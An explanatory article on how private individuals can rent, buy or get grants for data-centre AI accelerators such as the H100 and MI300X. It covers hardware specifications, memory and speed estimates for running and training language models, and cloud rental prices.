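# Private access to data-centre AI accelerators

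## The hardware, the jobs and the ways to get access

A data-centre AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors and are still called GPUs, but their makers design them for racks in cooled halls and sell them mainly to cloud companies, AI laboratories and supercomputing centres. Well-known examples are Nvidia's H100 and AMD's Instinct MI200 and MI300 series, all from 2021 to 2023. Private individuals also use accelerators, either by renting one by the hour over the internet, buying one second-hand, or winning a grant for time on a public machine.

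Two groups care about this access, and both need the same facts about the hardware. The first group wants to run or train a language model without depending on a company's service. The second, in government and AI safety research, wants to know what a person with such hardware can do. It also wants to know whether compute governance, which means controlling the hardware in order to control how AI develops, would work at all.

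### What separates an accelerator from a gaming card

In the technical post released with the H100, NVIDIA (2022) describes the chip as one for AI, scientific computing and data analysis, "but not graphics processing". Only two of the 66 processing clusters in the larger version can run graphics code. The obvious consumer comparison is the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card.

The biggest difference is memory. A neural network consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and an accelerator works at full speed only if it holds them in its own memory. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB. NVIDIA's product page for the GeForce RTX 5090 lists 32 GB, about half of what this model needs. AMD's brochure for the MI210 lists 64 GB, so the model just fits.

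Data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked right beside the processor. The H100 has five such stacks. HBM's price is justified by its bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read from memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the parameters again for each token, so bandwidth largely determines how fast the model writes. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* puts the gaming card's bandwidth at up to 1.8 TB/s, which is more than the MI210's 1.6 TB/s and close to the 2 TB/s of the card version of the H100.

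Arithmetic speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which data sheets usually give in TFLOPS, or trillions of FLOP/s. FLOP without the "/s" measures an amount of work. An H100 module running at its full theoretical speed of 989 TFLOPS performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. HMC Tech's database entry *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists the gaming card at 209.5 TFLOPS for 16-bit matrix arithmetic with 32-bit sums, which is more than the MI210's 181 TFLOPS and about a fifth of the H100 module's speed.

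The RTX 5090 also draws more power than an H100 card, 575 W against 350 W, but it has its own fans. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 card (2023) specifies a passive heat sink that needs airflow from the surrounding system. Servers provide this with loud fans at the front, but the owner of a desktop PC has to build a way to supply it.

Links between chips matter when a model is too big for one chip. The NVIDIA data sheet lists 900 GB/s per H100 module for NVLink, Nvidia's own link, and 128 GB/s for PCIe, the ordinary slot connection in a PC. The AMD data sheet lists seven links of 128 GB/s each for the MI300X, enough to connect it directly to every other accelerator in a group of eight. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, so several of them in one PC have to exchange data over PCIe.

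Programs use this hardware through a software layer, which is CUDA on Nvidia and ROCm on AMD. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models, works with both. AMD lists only 64-bit Linux as an operating system for the MI210, which will rule out some people's machines.

The distinction between the two kinds of product has blurred. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* notes that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card, has 96 GB of the same GDDR7 memory that the gaming card uses. This is more memory than an 80 GB H100 has.

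### Six accelerators compared

The table gives the manufacturers' own figures. Two of the six accelerators are mostly supercomputer parts. AMD advertised the MI250X as powering the first American exascale machine, and AMD (2025) presents the MI300A as the processor in El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. AMD released both MI300 models in 2023.

| Accelerator | Year | Memory | Bandwidth | Dense 16-bit speed | Maximum power | Physical form | Data sheet |
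|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | 2021 | 128 GB HBM2e | 3.2 TB/s | 383 TFLOPS | 500 or 560 W | OAM module | AMD |
| MI210 | 2022 | 64 GB HBM2e | 1.6 TB/s | 181 TFLOPS | 300 W | PCIe card | AMD |
| H100 PCIe | 2022 | 80 GB HBM2e | 2 TB/s | 756 TFLOPS | 350 W | PCIe card | NVIDIA |
| H100 SXM | 2022 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOPS | 700 W | SXM module | NVIDIA |
| MI300A | 2023 | 128 GB HBM3 | 5.3 TB/s | 981 TFLOPS | 550 W, or 760 W with liquid cooling | SH5 socket | AMD |
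| MI300X | 2023 | 192 GB HBM3 | 5.3 TB/s | 1,307 TFLOPS | 750 W | OAM module | AMD |

"Dense" in the speed column means without structured sparsity, a feature that lets recent chips skip half of the multiplications if two out of every four parameters are zero. Makers often advertise the doubled speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 module, with a footnote that the speed without sparsity is half of this. Ordinary models do not have their zeros in this pattern, so the halved figure is the relevant one. The MI200 series lacks this feature, so comparing it with a doubled figure makes it look twice as far behind as it is. AMD claims a 13.7-fold gain of the MI300X over the MI250X, but this compares 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity on the new chip to 16-bit arithmetic without it on the old one. The like-for-like gain in the table is 3.4-fold.

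These are also theoretical peaks, and real jobs run well below them.

The MI250X's 128 GB is split between two processor dies, so a 100 GB model has to be spread over both, much as it would over two separate accelerators. AnandTech's *AMD Releases Instinct MI210 Accelerator* explains that the MI250, which has the same two-die build, has 64 GB on each die, and that the MI210 is one of those dies on a card. The MI300A also has 128 GB, but its accelerator shares that memory with an ordinary processor. Lockwood describes the chip as an MI300X with a quarter replaced by that processor, which is consistent with the table, where the MI300A's speed is almost exactly three quarters of the MI300X's.

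### Cards and modules

For a private person, the physical form column matters more than the speed column. The MI210 and H100 PCIe are cards that each take up two ordinary slots and are 10.5 inches long, so they fit in a large PC. The MI250X, MI300X and H100 SXM are flat modules that need a special board. The AMD modules use a format called OAM, and the Nvidia module uses one called SXM. The MI300A needs its own socket.

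A card that fits a machine's slot may still be unusable in it. The workstation builder Puget Systems warns on its page for a later H100 card, *NVIDIA H100 NVL 94GB PCI-E 5.0 Passive*, that the fanless heat sink makes these cards usable only in purpose-built systems. Server makers appear to agree. Lenovo Press's product guide of May 2024 lists the 80 GB card as compatible with nine rack servers and none of the company's tower machines. People run such cards at home with improvised cooling, but no manufacturer supports this.

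The H100 card is also slower than the module, with about three quarters of its arithmetic speed and 60% of its bandwidth. But it uses half the power, which is a reasonable trade for someone paying a household electricity bill. Cards can also use NVLink, but only in pairs, with three bridges across the top. For anyone buying new, NVIDIA's current product page no longer lists the 80 GB card, only the module and the 94 GB NVL card.

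AMD sells the MI300X as a platform of eight modules on one board, and Nvidia's partners build SXM servers with four or eight. Such a server is called a node, and data centres combine nodes into larger clusters. Eight MI300X modules have about 1.5 TB of memory in total and alone draw 6 kW, more than a household socket supplies. Almost nobody owns such a server privately, but an individual can rent a single module, or all eight for a few hours.

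One exception is a slim Supermicro server built around a single H100, which has 96 GB of HBM and can reach a further 480 GB of slower memory over a fast link. Supermicro's product page, *ARS-111GL-NHR*, now marks the server as discontinued.

### The three jobs

People want this hardware for inference, fine-tuning or training from scratch, and the three make very different demands.

Inference means running a finished model. It has a prefill phase, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once, and a decode phase, in which it writes the answer token by token. Prefill speed depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and decode speed on memory bandwidth. A private person needs an open-weight model for this, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many of the large ones are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the active parameters) for each token. This reduces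 the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory, but hardly reduces the memory needed, since the next token may use different parameters. An accelerator with a lot of memory, such as the MI300X, therefore suits these models well.

People with less memory usually turn to quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits, the 30-billion-parameter model shrinks from 60 GB to about 15 GB and fits on the gaming card with room to spare. Quantisation saves memory on any hardware, but it speeds up arithmetic only on some. The H100 and MI300X run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit rate, while the MI210 runs at the same 181 trillion operations a second at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

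Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples to teach it a style, a subject or a habit. Full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as inference because the computer stores extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts. LoRA, the method most individuals use, avoids most of that overhead by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed.

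Training from scratch starts with random parameters and a very large body of text. Total FLOP limits the training, and so do the links between accelerators, because any large run uses many accelerators that must constantly exchange results. An individual can train a small model from scratch, but not one that rivals the leading models.

The H100 is in the middle of this range. According to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), it is now used for real-time inference, fine-tuning and training small and medium-sized models.

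### Why not just pay for a model service?

For most people a paid service is the better choice, because it needs no setup and the strongest commercial models cannot be downloaded. Saving money is rarely a good reason to run a model privately. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a model on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, but this assumes full utilisation, with enough requests to keep the machine busy around the clock. Someone who leaves the machine on all day and uses a hundredth of its capacity pays a hundred times as much per token. Ornn sells data on compute prices and has an interest in the market.

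Privacy is one good reason to run a model on owned or rented hardware, because whatever a user types into a paid service passes through the provider's computers. Nvidia advertises that models on its gaming cards run "fully private", which is a reasonable claim for a home machine with no outside connection. A rented accelerator falls between a paid service and a home machine, since the data sits on someone else's server. The H100 has a protected mode that seals off data while the chip works on it, which helps if the rental company has switched it on.

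Researchers often need to record the intermediate values a model computes at every layer, change them and see how the answer changes. Much of the research on how language models work internally depends on this. Researchers can do it when they run the model themselves, whereas a service returns only text and perhaps some probabilities.

Others want a modified model, such as one they have fine-tuned on their own records or one that no longer refuses certain requests. Some experiments run unattended for days and produce hundreds of thousands of generations. A service may throttle such a run, change the model halfway through or close the account. A downloaded model stays the same, so somebody else can repeat the experiment a year later.

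Academics who study how safety training works need roughly the same access as people who want to remove it from a model. This is a large part of why private hardware concerns regulators.

### Rent, buy or apply

- Renting suits a person with a job of hours or weeks, or one who needs modules. The unit is the GPU-hour, one accelerator for one hour, at about $3.28 for an H100 in early September 2026 by the figure that 정 reports.
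- Buying suits someone who will use the machine most days, or whose data must not leave the house, and who does not mind noise and some metalwork. In practice this means a card, usually second-hand.
- Applying for an allocation, a grant of time on a public or sponsored machine, suits a researcher with a defined project and the patience to write a proposal. It is also the likeliest way to get near an MI250X or MI300A.

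### Why the older generations still matter

None of the six is new. AMD launched the MI210 on 22 March 2022, so it is four and a half years old. According to NVIDIA's slides (2025), the Blackwell Ultra generation has 288 GB of memory and up to 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, in racks that join 72 accelerators into one system. AMD's MI350X matches both figures and draws 1,000 W, according to HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI350X vs AMD Instinct MI300A Full Specs*. It is again an OAM module, so neither is a card for a PC.

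An individual who wants one will also have to wait behind companies. Supply of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations falls short of demand, and 정 reports that firms that could not get enough of them have gone back to the H100. At the September rates, an hour on an H100 still cost about half as much as an hour on a B200, a Blackwell chip. The H100 is often sufficient for a model that fits in 80 GB.

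Waiting to buy discarded accelerators works less well for private users than it used to, because old chips no longer lose value as predictably. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, using figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that H100 rents have risen by 35% since January 2026 and that even the 2020 A100 costs more than it did then. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn attributes part of this lasting value to open-weight models, which give older chips useful work. Individuals can therefore rent older hardware for longer, but fewer used chips reach the second-hand market and they cost more.

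## Working out how much hardware a job needs

A few multiplications are enough to work out whether a model fits on a machine and roughly what its maximum speed there would be. The inputs are the model's parameter count and layer sizes, which its download page normally gives, and the accelerator's memory, bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

### Memory for the weights

A trained model's parameters are usually called its weights. The memory they take is their number multiplied by the bytes per weight, which is 2 at 16 bits, 1 at 8 bits and 0.5 at 4 bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore take 140, 70 or 35 GB.

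Real files are somewhat larger, especially at 4 bits. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, on 1 December 2026. It is a convenient test because it comes in three precisions, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the size of each. AMD's *Llama.cpp Meets Instinct* gives the size of a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and Raschka's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE* gives the size of a recent Nvidia model. The table converts these last two sizes to GB from GiB, a unit 7% larger.

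| Model | Parameters | Precision | Plain arithmetic | Actual size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 1,100 billion | 16-bit | 2,200 GB | 2,220 GB | eTeknix |
| Ergo | 1,100 billion | 8-bit | 1,100 GB | 1,170 GB | eTeknix |
| Ergo | 1,100 billion | 4-bit | 550 GB | 626 GB | eTeknix |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 4-bit | 336 GB | 404 GB | AMD |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 4-bit | 275 GB | 354 GB | Raschka |

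For a 4-bit model, 0.6 bytes per parameter is a safer assumption than 0.5. Part of the extra space is for scaling factors. In MXFP4, Ergo's 4-bit format, every block of 32 parameters shares an 8-bit factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per parameter. Model makers also tend to leave sensitive layers at a higher precision.

### The KV cache and the margin

A model does not process the whole text again for each new token. In every layer with ordinary attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones), it keeps two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. These make up the KV cache:

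KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Attention runs in several parallel parts called heads, and the head size is the length of one key. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) lists 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 131 KB per token. A short chat therefore needs little memory, but at the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens the cache takes 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. Each simultaneous user needs a separate cache.

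A large model does not necessarily have a large cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed record of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, so the formula above does not apply to it. Its cache takes about 70 KB per token, roughly half of what Llama 3.1 8B needs, although DeepSeek-V3 has more than 80 times the parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers, but according to Raschka 48 of them are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a record of fixed size, and another 48 are expert layers, which keep none. At most 12 layers therefore add to the cache with each token.

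The program also needs working memory for intermediate results. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reserves about 90% of each accelerator's memory by default for everything it does, so it is sensible to leave at least 10% out of the calculation. Even 10% can be too little. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 8,192 tokens of text, Chen calculated 15.7 GB for weights and cache together, but memory use peaked at 23.2 GB on a 24 GB card. He was running ordinary PyTorch code for an experiment, and a serving program would probably have managed memory better.

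### Generation speed

During decode, the bytes that the accelerator reads for each token set the ceiling for a single user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of cache)

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the accelerator has to read all of them from memory each time. For 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, that is 140 GB per token, so an MI300X with 5.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth can generate at most 38 tokens a second, ignoring the cache. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, or 110 GB at 16 bits. The same bandwidth would allow at most 48 tokens a second, but Ergo needs about sixteen times as much memory as the dense model.

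In prefill the accelerator reads the weights once for many prompt tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed instead. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For the dense 70-billion-parameter model this is 140 billion FLOP per token, so an MI300X at its theoretical peak could process about 9,300 tokens a second. A 10,000-token prompt would then take at least 1.1 seconds to process before the answer starts. Comparing each token with all earlier ones adds further time, especially for very long prompts.

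Both cases follow from the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states as a maximum speed of min(P, B × I). P is the peak arithmetic speed, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of FLOP performed per byte read. On an H100 module, the two limits are equal when I is about 295 FLOP per byte. A 16-bit model generating text for one user performs about 1 FLOP per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

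### Serving several users at once

Serving several users in a batch puts some of this idle capacity to use. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the memory traffic for one decode step, in which every user receives one token:

bytes per step = weights + users × cache per user

All users share one copy of the weights, so the weights require little more hardware for ten users than for one. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that each user's cache, by contrast, is useful only to that user, so reading it stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch is. With long texts, the gain from adding users is therefore much smaller.

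Mixture-of-experts models also gain less from small batches, because different users' tokens need different experts. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that each layer of Ergo has one expert that all tokens share and 256 others, of which each token uses eight. If the choices were random and even, 32 users would together need about 64% of the 256 at every step. The accelerator would then read about thirteen times as much data as for one user, so total output would rise only about 2.5-fold, compared with nearly 32-fold for a dense model with short texts. Larger batches do better because nearly every expert is in use before more users are added.

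Some large operators run prefill and decode on separate machines, each suited to its phase. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a 2026 survey of KV cache management, notes that the benefit depends on the mix of requests, the cost of the links and the size of the system. Separating the two phases is unlikely to be worthwhile for someone with one machine.

### Memory and work for training

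Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters, takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps

An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB, and a 70-billion-parameter model 1,120 GB. Neither figure includes activations, the intermediate results that training has to keep until it has calculated the gradients. Their memory use grows with the length of the examples and the number processed together. A program can save memory by discarding some activations and recalculating them later, but this takes more computation.

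LoRA on 4-bit weights needs far less memory. The 70 billion frozen parameters take 42 GB at 0.6 bytes each. If LoRA adds 200 million trainable parameters, these take about 3 GB more at 16 bytes each. The total of about 45 GB leaves room for modest activations on a single 64 GB MI210 or 80 GB H100.

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is easier to estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

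Running the model forward, as in prefill, takes 2 of the 6 FLOP, and calculating gradients takes the other 4. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen parameters, so it needs closer to 4 FLOP in total. For a mixture-of-experts model, the memory estimate uses total parameters and the work estimate uses active parameters.

Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 module would need 1.3 hours at its theoretical peak, or 3.4 hours at 40% of that peak, which is a respectable rate in practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula. One H100 running at 40% of peak would need almost 58 years to do this.

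### Splitting a model across accelerators

The two main ways to run a model that is too big for one accelerator make very different demands on the links.

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer, so that every accelerator works on every token. Each one reads only its own share of the weights, so their memory bandwidths add up. Two H100 modules together have 6.7 TB/s, which raises the upper limit for the dense 70-billion-parameter model to 48 tokens a second. The drawback is that the accelerators have to combine their partial results about twice per layer.

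Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so it needs about 160 exchanges for each token. During decode each exchange carries only 16 KB, so the delay matters more than the link's bandwidth. At 20 microseconds each, the exchanges add about 3 milliseconds to a token that would otherwise take 21. During prefill the volume of data also matters. For a 10,000-token prompt, two H100 cards each send the other about 26 GB. This takes about 0.4 seconds over PCIe at full speed in each direction, nearly half as long as the arithmetic would take at peak speed. Over a 900 GB/s NVLink connection it takes about 0.06 seconds.

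Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a run of whole layers. One card might hold layers 1 to 40 and the other layers 41 to 80. The cards make only one 16 KB transfer per token, so an ordinary PCIe slot is fast enough, and often a network cable is too. But with one user, each card sits idle while the other works. Two H100 modules then provide twice the memory of one but decode no faster, at most 24 tokens a second here. Several users can keep both cards busy, because one card can work on one user's token while the other works on another's.

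Large models are usually split using tensor parallelism inside a node and pipeline parallelism between nodes. AMD's guide to vLLM uses eight-way tensor parallelism on a node of eight MI300X accelerators. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* gives a command for two-way tensor parallelism, for a model whose 8-bit weights take about 119 GB, too much for one 80 GB card. The number of accelerators is normally a power of two because it has to divide the model's attention heads evenly, so adding a third card to a pair often doesn't help. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes running one model across two of its DGX Station machines over a fast network link, because the largest models no longer fit on one.

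### Example: a dense model with 70 billion parameters

At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 70B takes 140 GB. It needs two 80 GB H100s or one 192 GB MI300X.

The model fits on both options, but only just on the two H100s. With 10% of the memory set aside, the pair has 144 GB to use, and the weights leave 4 GB of that for the cache. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 KV heads of size 128, so its cache takes 328 KB per token and 4 GB holds about 12,000 tokens across all users. The MI300X has about 33 GB left, enough for 100,000 tokens. 8-bit weights are probably the better choice on two H100s because they free another 70 GB.

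The MI300X can also serve a small group. Ten users, each with 8,192 tokens of text, need 27 GB of cache in total. Every step then reads 167 GB and produces one token for each user, so each user gets at most about 32 tokens a second, and the group gets at most 318. A single user with the same amount of text would get at most 37 tokens a second.

### Example: a model with a trillion parameters

A trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter and 1,000 GB at 8 bits. A node of eight H100s has 640 GB, so it can hold only the 4-bit version, while a node of eight MI300Xs has 1,536 GB and can hold either.

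Ergo's 4-bit version actually takes 626 GB, which leaves less than 2 GB per accelerator on an H100 node for the cache and everything else, so in practice it does not fit. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, the page for another trillion-parameter model, lists Dell servers with H200, B300, MI300X and MI355X accelerators as compatible, but none with the H100. An H100 node is better suited to models of around 700 billion parameters or fewer. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* recommends an H100 node for the 4-bit version of its 675-billion-parameter model, and newer H200s or B200s for the 8-bit version.

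With the usual 10% of its memory set aside, the MI300X node still has about 756 GB left for the cache with Ergo's 4-bit version and 212 GB with the 8-bit version. The 16-bit version would need two such nodes. Neither the MI300X nor the H100 has 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the software has to expand the numbers before using them, and the 4-bit version does not speed up the arithmetic.

Mint, citing the documentation for the serving program SGLang, gives a minimum of four Nvidia GB300 accelerators for the 4-bit version. Two would have only 576 GB of memory, at 288 GB each, and three are awkward for tensor parallelism.

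Only Ergo's active parameters affect its speed. At 4 bits they take about 31 GB, so with the layers spread over the eight MI300X as a pipeline, one user could get at most 169 tokens a second. A dense model of the same total size would reach about 8. Eight-way tensor parallelism raises Ergo's theoretical ceiling to about 1,350, though nobody should expect to reach that in practice. Amazon reports just over 400 on its own Trainium3 chips.

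### Where estimates go wrong

Many people check that the weights fit but forget the cache. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, which has 14 GB of weights but needs 50 GB of cache for a text of 100,000 tokens. The weights would fit on a 24 GB gaming card, but the job needs an 80 GB accelerator. CodeLlama is an older design that uses four times as much cache per token as Llama 3.1 8B, but the mistake is just as easy to make with a new model. Ergo accepts up to a million tokens, according to Mint, and anyone who uses them all needs enough memory for the cache.

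Another mistake is to estimate speed from total parameters instead of the parameters used per token. AMD ran the 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 on eight MI300X with llama.cpp, a free inference program that by default splits a model by layers, and measured about 37 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, or about 22 GB, so dividing the bandwidth of one MI300X by 22 GB gives a ceiling of about 238 tokens a second. Dividing by the full 404 GB gives a ceiling of 13, which is below the measured speed.

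The measured speed was therefore less than a sixth of what the hardware allows. Prefill fell even further short of its limit, with AMD measuring 439 tokens a second on a 512-token prompt, while the peak arithmetic speed of even one MI300X would allow over 17,000. At the measured rates, a 4,096-token prompt takes almost ten seconds to process. These results came after AMD had put considerable work into llama.cpp, but it started as a program for ordinary processors, so one designed for data-centre hardware should do better.

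Chen's measurements suggest that the gap between theoretical and actual decode speed is largest on the fastest chips. He timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia accelerators, with one user and 16-bit weights. On one of these models, with a short text, the slow L4 reached about 81% of its theoretical speed, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's memory bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

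Chen's explanation is that the computer's main processor has to start each of the many small operations in a decode step, and a fast accelerator finishes them so quickly that this overhead dominates. To test this, he recorded the whole sequence of operations once and replayed it, which removes most of the overhead. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%. This supports his explanation, but most of the H100's shortfall remains, so something else must also be slowing it down. Large models do more work per operation, so they should lose a smaller share of their speed to this overhead.

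Quantisation can also give a smaller speed-up than expected, for similar reasons. Storing the weights in 4 bits should make decode almost four times as fast as storing them in 16 bits. Chen tested three software packages on the L4, and the speed-ups were 3.6, 1.4 and 1.05 times.

For a large model on well-tuned software, half of the decode ceiling is a reasonable first guess, and for a small model with one user, a quarter is safer. Tuning can matter more than the choice of chip. *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) reports a case on H200s where tuning cut the time within which 90% of requests received their first token from 59 seconds to 3.8. No formula here would have predicted either number, so it is worth renting the hardware for an hour and timing the actual job before committing to anything larger.

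## Renting accelerators by the hour

Renting is the quickest way for a private person to use a data-centre accelerator, but the same chip can cost several times as much at one provider as at another. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists H100 rates from $1.73 to $12.29 per GPU-hour. Akash, which rents out H100s itself, published the comparison on its site, and rates change often, so it is worth checking the provider's own price list before renting.

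| Provider | Type | What the customer rents | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Marketplace | One H100, interruptible | from $1.73 |
| RunPod Community Cloud | Marketplace | One H100 PCIe | $1.99 |
| Akash | Marketplace | One H100 SXM | $2.73 |
| RunPod Secure Cloud | Specialist cloud | One H100 PCIe | $2.89 |
| Lambda | Specialist cloud | One H100 PCIe | $3.29 |
| Lambda | Specialist cloud | H100 SXM | $3.99 |
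| CoreWeave | Specialist cloud | Node of eight H100 SXM | $6.16 |
| Amazon (AWS) | Large cloud | One H100 SXM or a node of eight | $6.88 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Large cloud | One H100 NVL | $6.98 |
| Google Cloud | Large cloud | Node of eight H100 SXM | $11.06 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Large cloud | Node of eight H100 SXM | $12.29 |

Narahari checked the Akash rate on 3 November 2026 and the others on 12 September.

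### Marketplaces, specialist clouds and large clouds

Peer-to-peer marketplaces, where people and small firms rent out their own machines, are usually the cheapest option. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, gives a median price of $2.00 an hour for an H100 SXM on Vast.ai, with offers from $1.33. Customers usually need only an email address and some prepaid credit, and some marketplaces accept cryptocurrency.

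The drawback of renting is the lack of privacy, because the machine's owner controls the system the customer's program runs on and could in principle copy the disk or read the memory. Encrypting the files doesn't help much, because the program has to decrypt them to use them. The risk hardly matters for someone running a public model on public data, but it makes a stranger's machine unsuitable for medical records.

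Specialist GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, charge a fixed rate for machines they run themselves. They normally require a payment card or prepaid credit and may limit how much a new customer can rent. Longer contracts involve more money up front. The contract prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* assume the customer pays 25% in advance for terms of three months or more. The provider's staff could still access a customer's data, but they work under a contract, and the customer can hold the company responsible. Customers who need their data to stay in Europe don't necessarily pay much extra. Spheron (2026), another vendor, found H100s at the French company Scaleway for $2.87 to $3.31 an hour in July.

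Large cloud companies charge the most. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts their list prices at three to six times those of the cheapest neoclouds for the same GPU. Part of the premium pays for security certifications, a choice of regions and managed services, which a hospital may need but a hobbyist probably doesn't. These companies usually bill after use, so they are careful with new customers. A new account often has a GPU quota of zero, and its owner has to request an increase, which may be refused. Their staff could in principle access customers' data, though audits and internal controls make this less likely. Microsoft and Google have both offered machines with the H100's protected mode switched on, which is the best option for sensitive data on rented hardware.

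None of these checks proves who the customer is or what the job is for, so some governments have proposed identification rules.

### Interruptible, on-demand or reserved

On-demand means that the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. Interruptible capacity, also called spot, is cheaper, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice. A reservation commits the customer to a fixed term. Narahari compares typical discounts with a median on-demand price of $3.39:

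- Interruptible machines cost about half as much, $1.60 to $1.80 an hour.
- A one-year reservation costs 28% less, about $2.44 an hour.
- A three-year reservation costs 49% less, about $1.73 an hour.

Very few private customers should reserve an accelerator for a year. At $2.44 an hour, a one-year reservation costs about $21,400, whether or not the customer uses the machine. This is cheaper than on-demand rental only for someone who would otherwise rent for more than 72% of the year, and at that level of use buying a card is worth considering too.

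Shorter bookings are more useful. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, machines booked in advance for fixed dates. Westenberg (2026) reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that their price rose from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October 2026. The higher price is still below the on-demand rate Narahari lists for AWS, and the customer knows the machine will be there.

### One card or a whole node

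Some providers rent H100s only as complete nodes. Spheron gives CoreWeave's price as $49.24 an hour for a node of eight, so a customer who needs one card also pays for seven idle ones. For a job that fits on one card, a provider that rents single cards makes more sense, even if it charges a little more per GPU-hour.

Eight cards rented separately are not a substitute for an eight-card node, because they may be in different machines or even different buildings, and an ordinary network is far too slow for tensor parallelism. Marketplaces often have machines with two or four accelerators, but the customer should check whether the accelerators communicate over NVLink or only PCIe.

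### Renting an MI300X

An MI300X can be cheap to rent when one is available. On 3 December 2026, Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed a single MI300X on RunPod's Community Cloud for $0.50 an hour. The lowest rate on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was $1.11. DigitalOcean and the small AMD specialist Hot Aisle have also rented out single MI300Xs.

At these prices an MI300X is a bargain for inference. One is enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, while the same job would take two H100s, which cost $5.78 an hour at RunPod's Secure Cloud rate. But a customer shouldn't plan a project around the lowest listing. Unit Price Index earns commissions on rentals, and a community machine may disappear the next day. GPUTable lists an H100 SXM for $0.158 an hour, which is either a mistake or an offer few people will get.

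Sarı reported in May 2026 that the median posted rate for the newest GPUs, including AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's B200 and B300, had roughly doubled in a year. That median could have doubled without any change in the MI300X's price, so it is hard to say how MI300X rents have changed.

AMD gives developers free time on the MI300X through its developer cloud. When the service opened in 2025, the initial offer was 25 hours, with more for people with a suitable project, though the terms may have changed since. At $1.11 an hour, 25 hours are worth about $28, but that is enough time to find out whether a program runs on AMD hardware before paying for anything.

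### How H100 rents have changed

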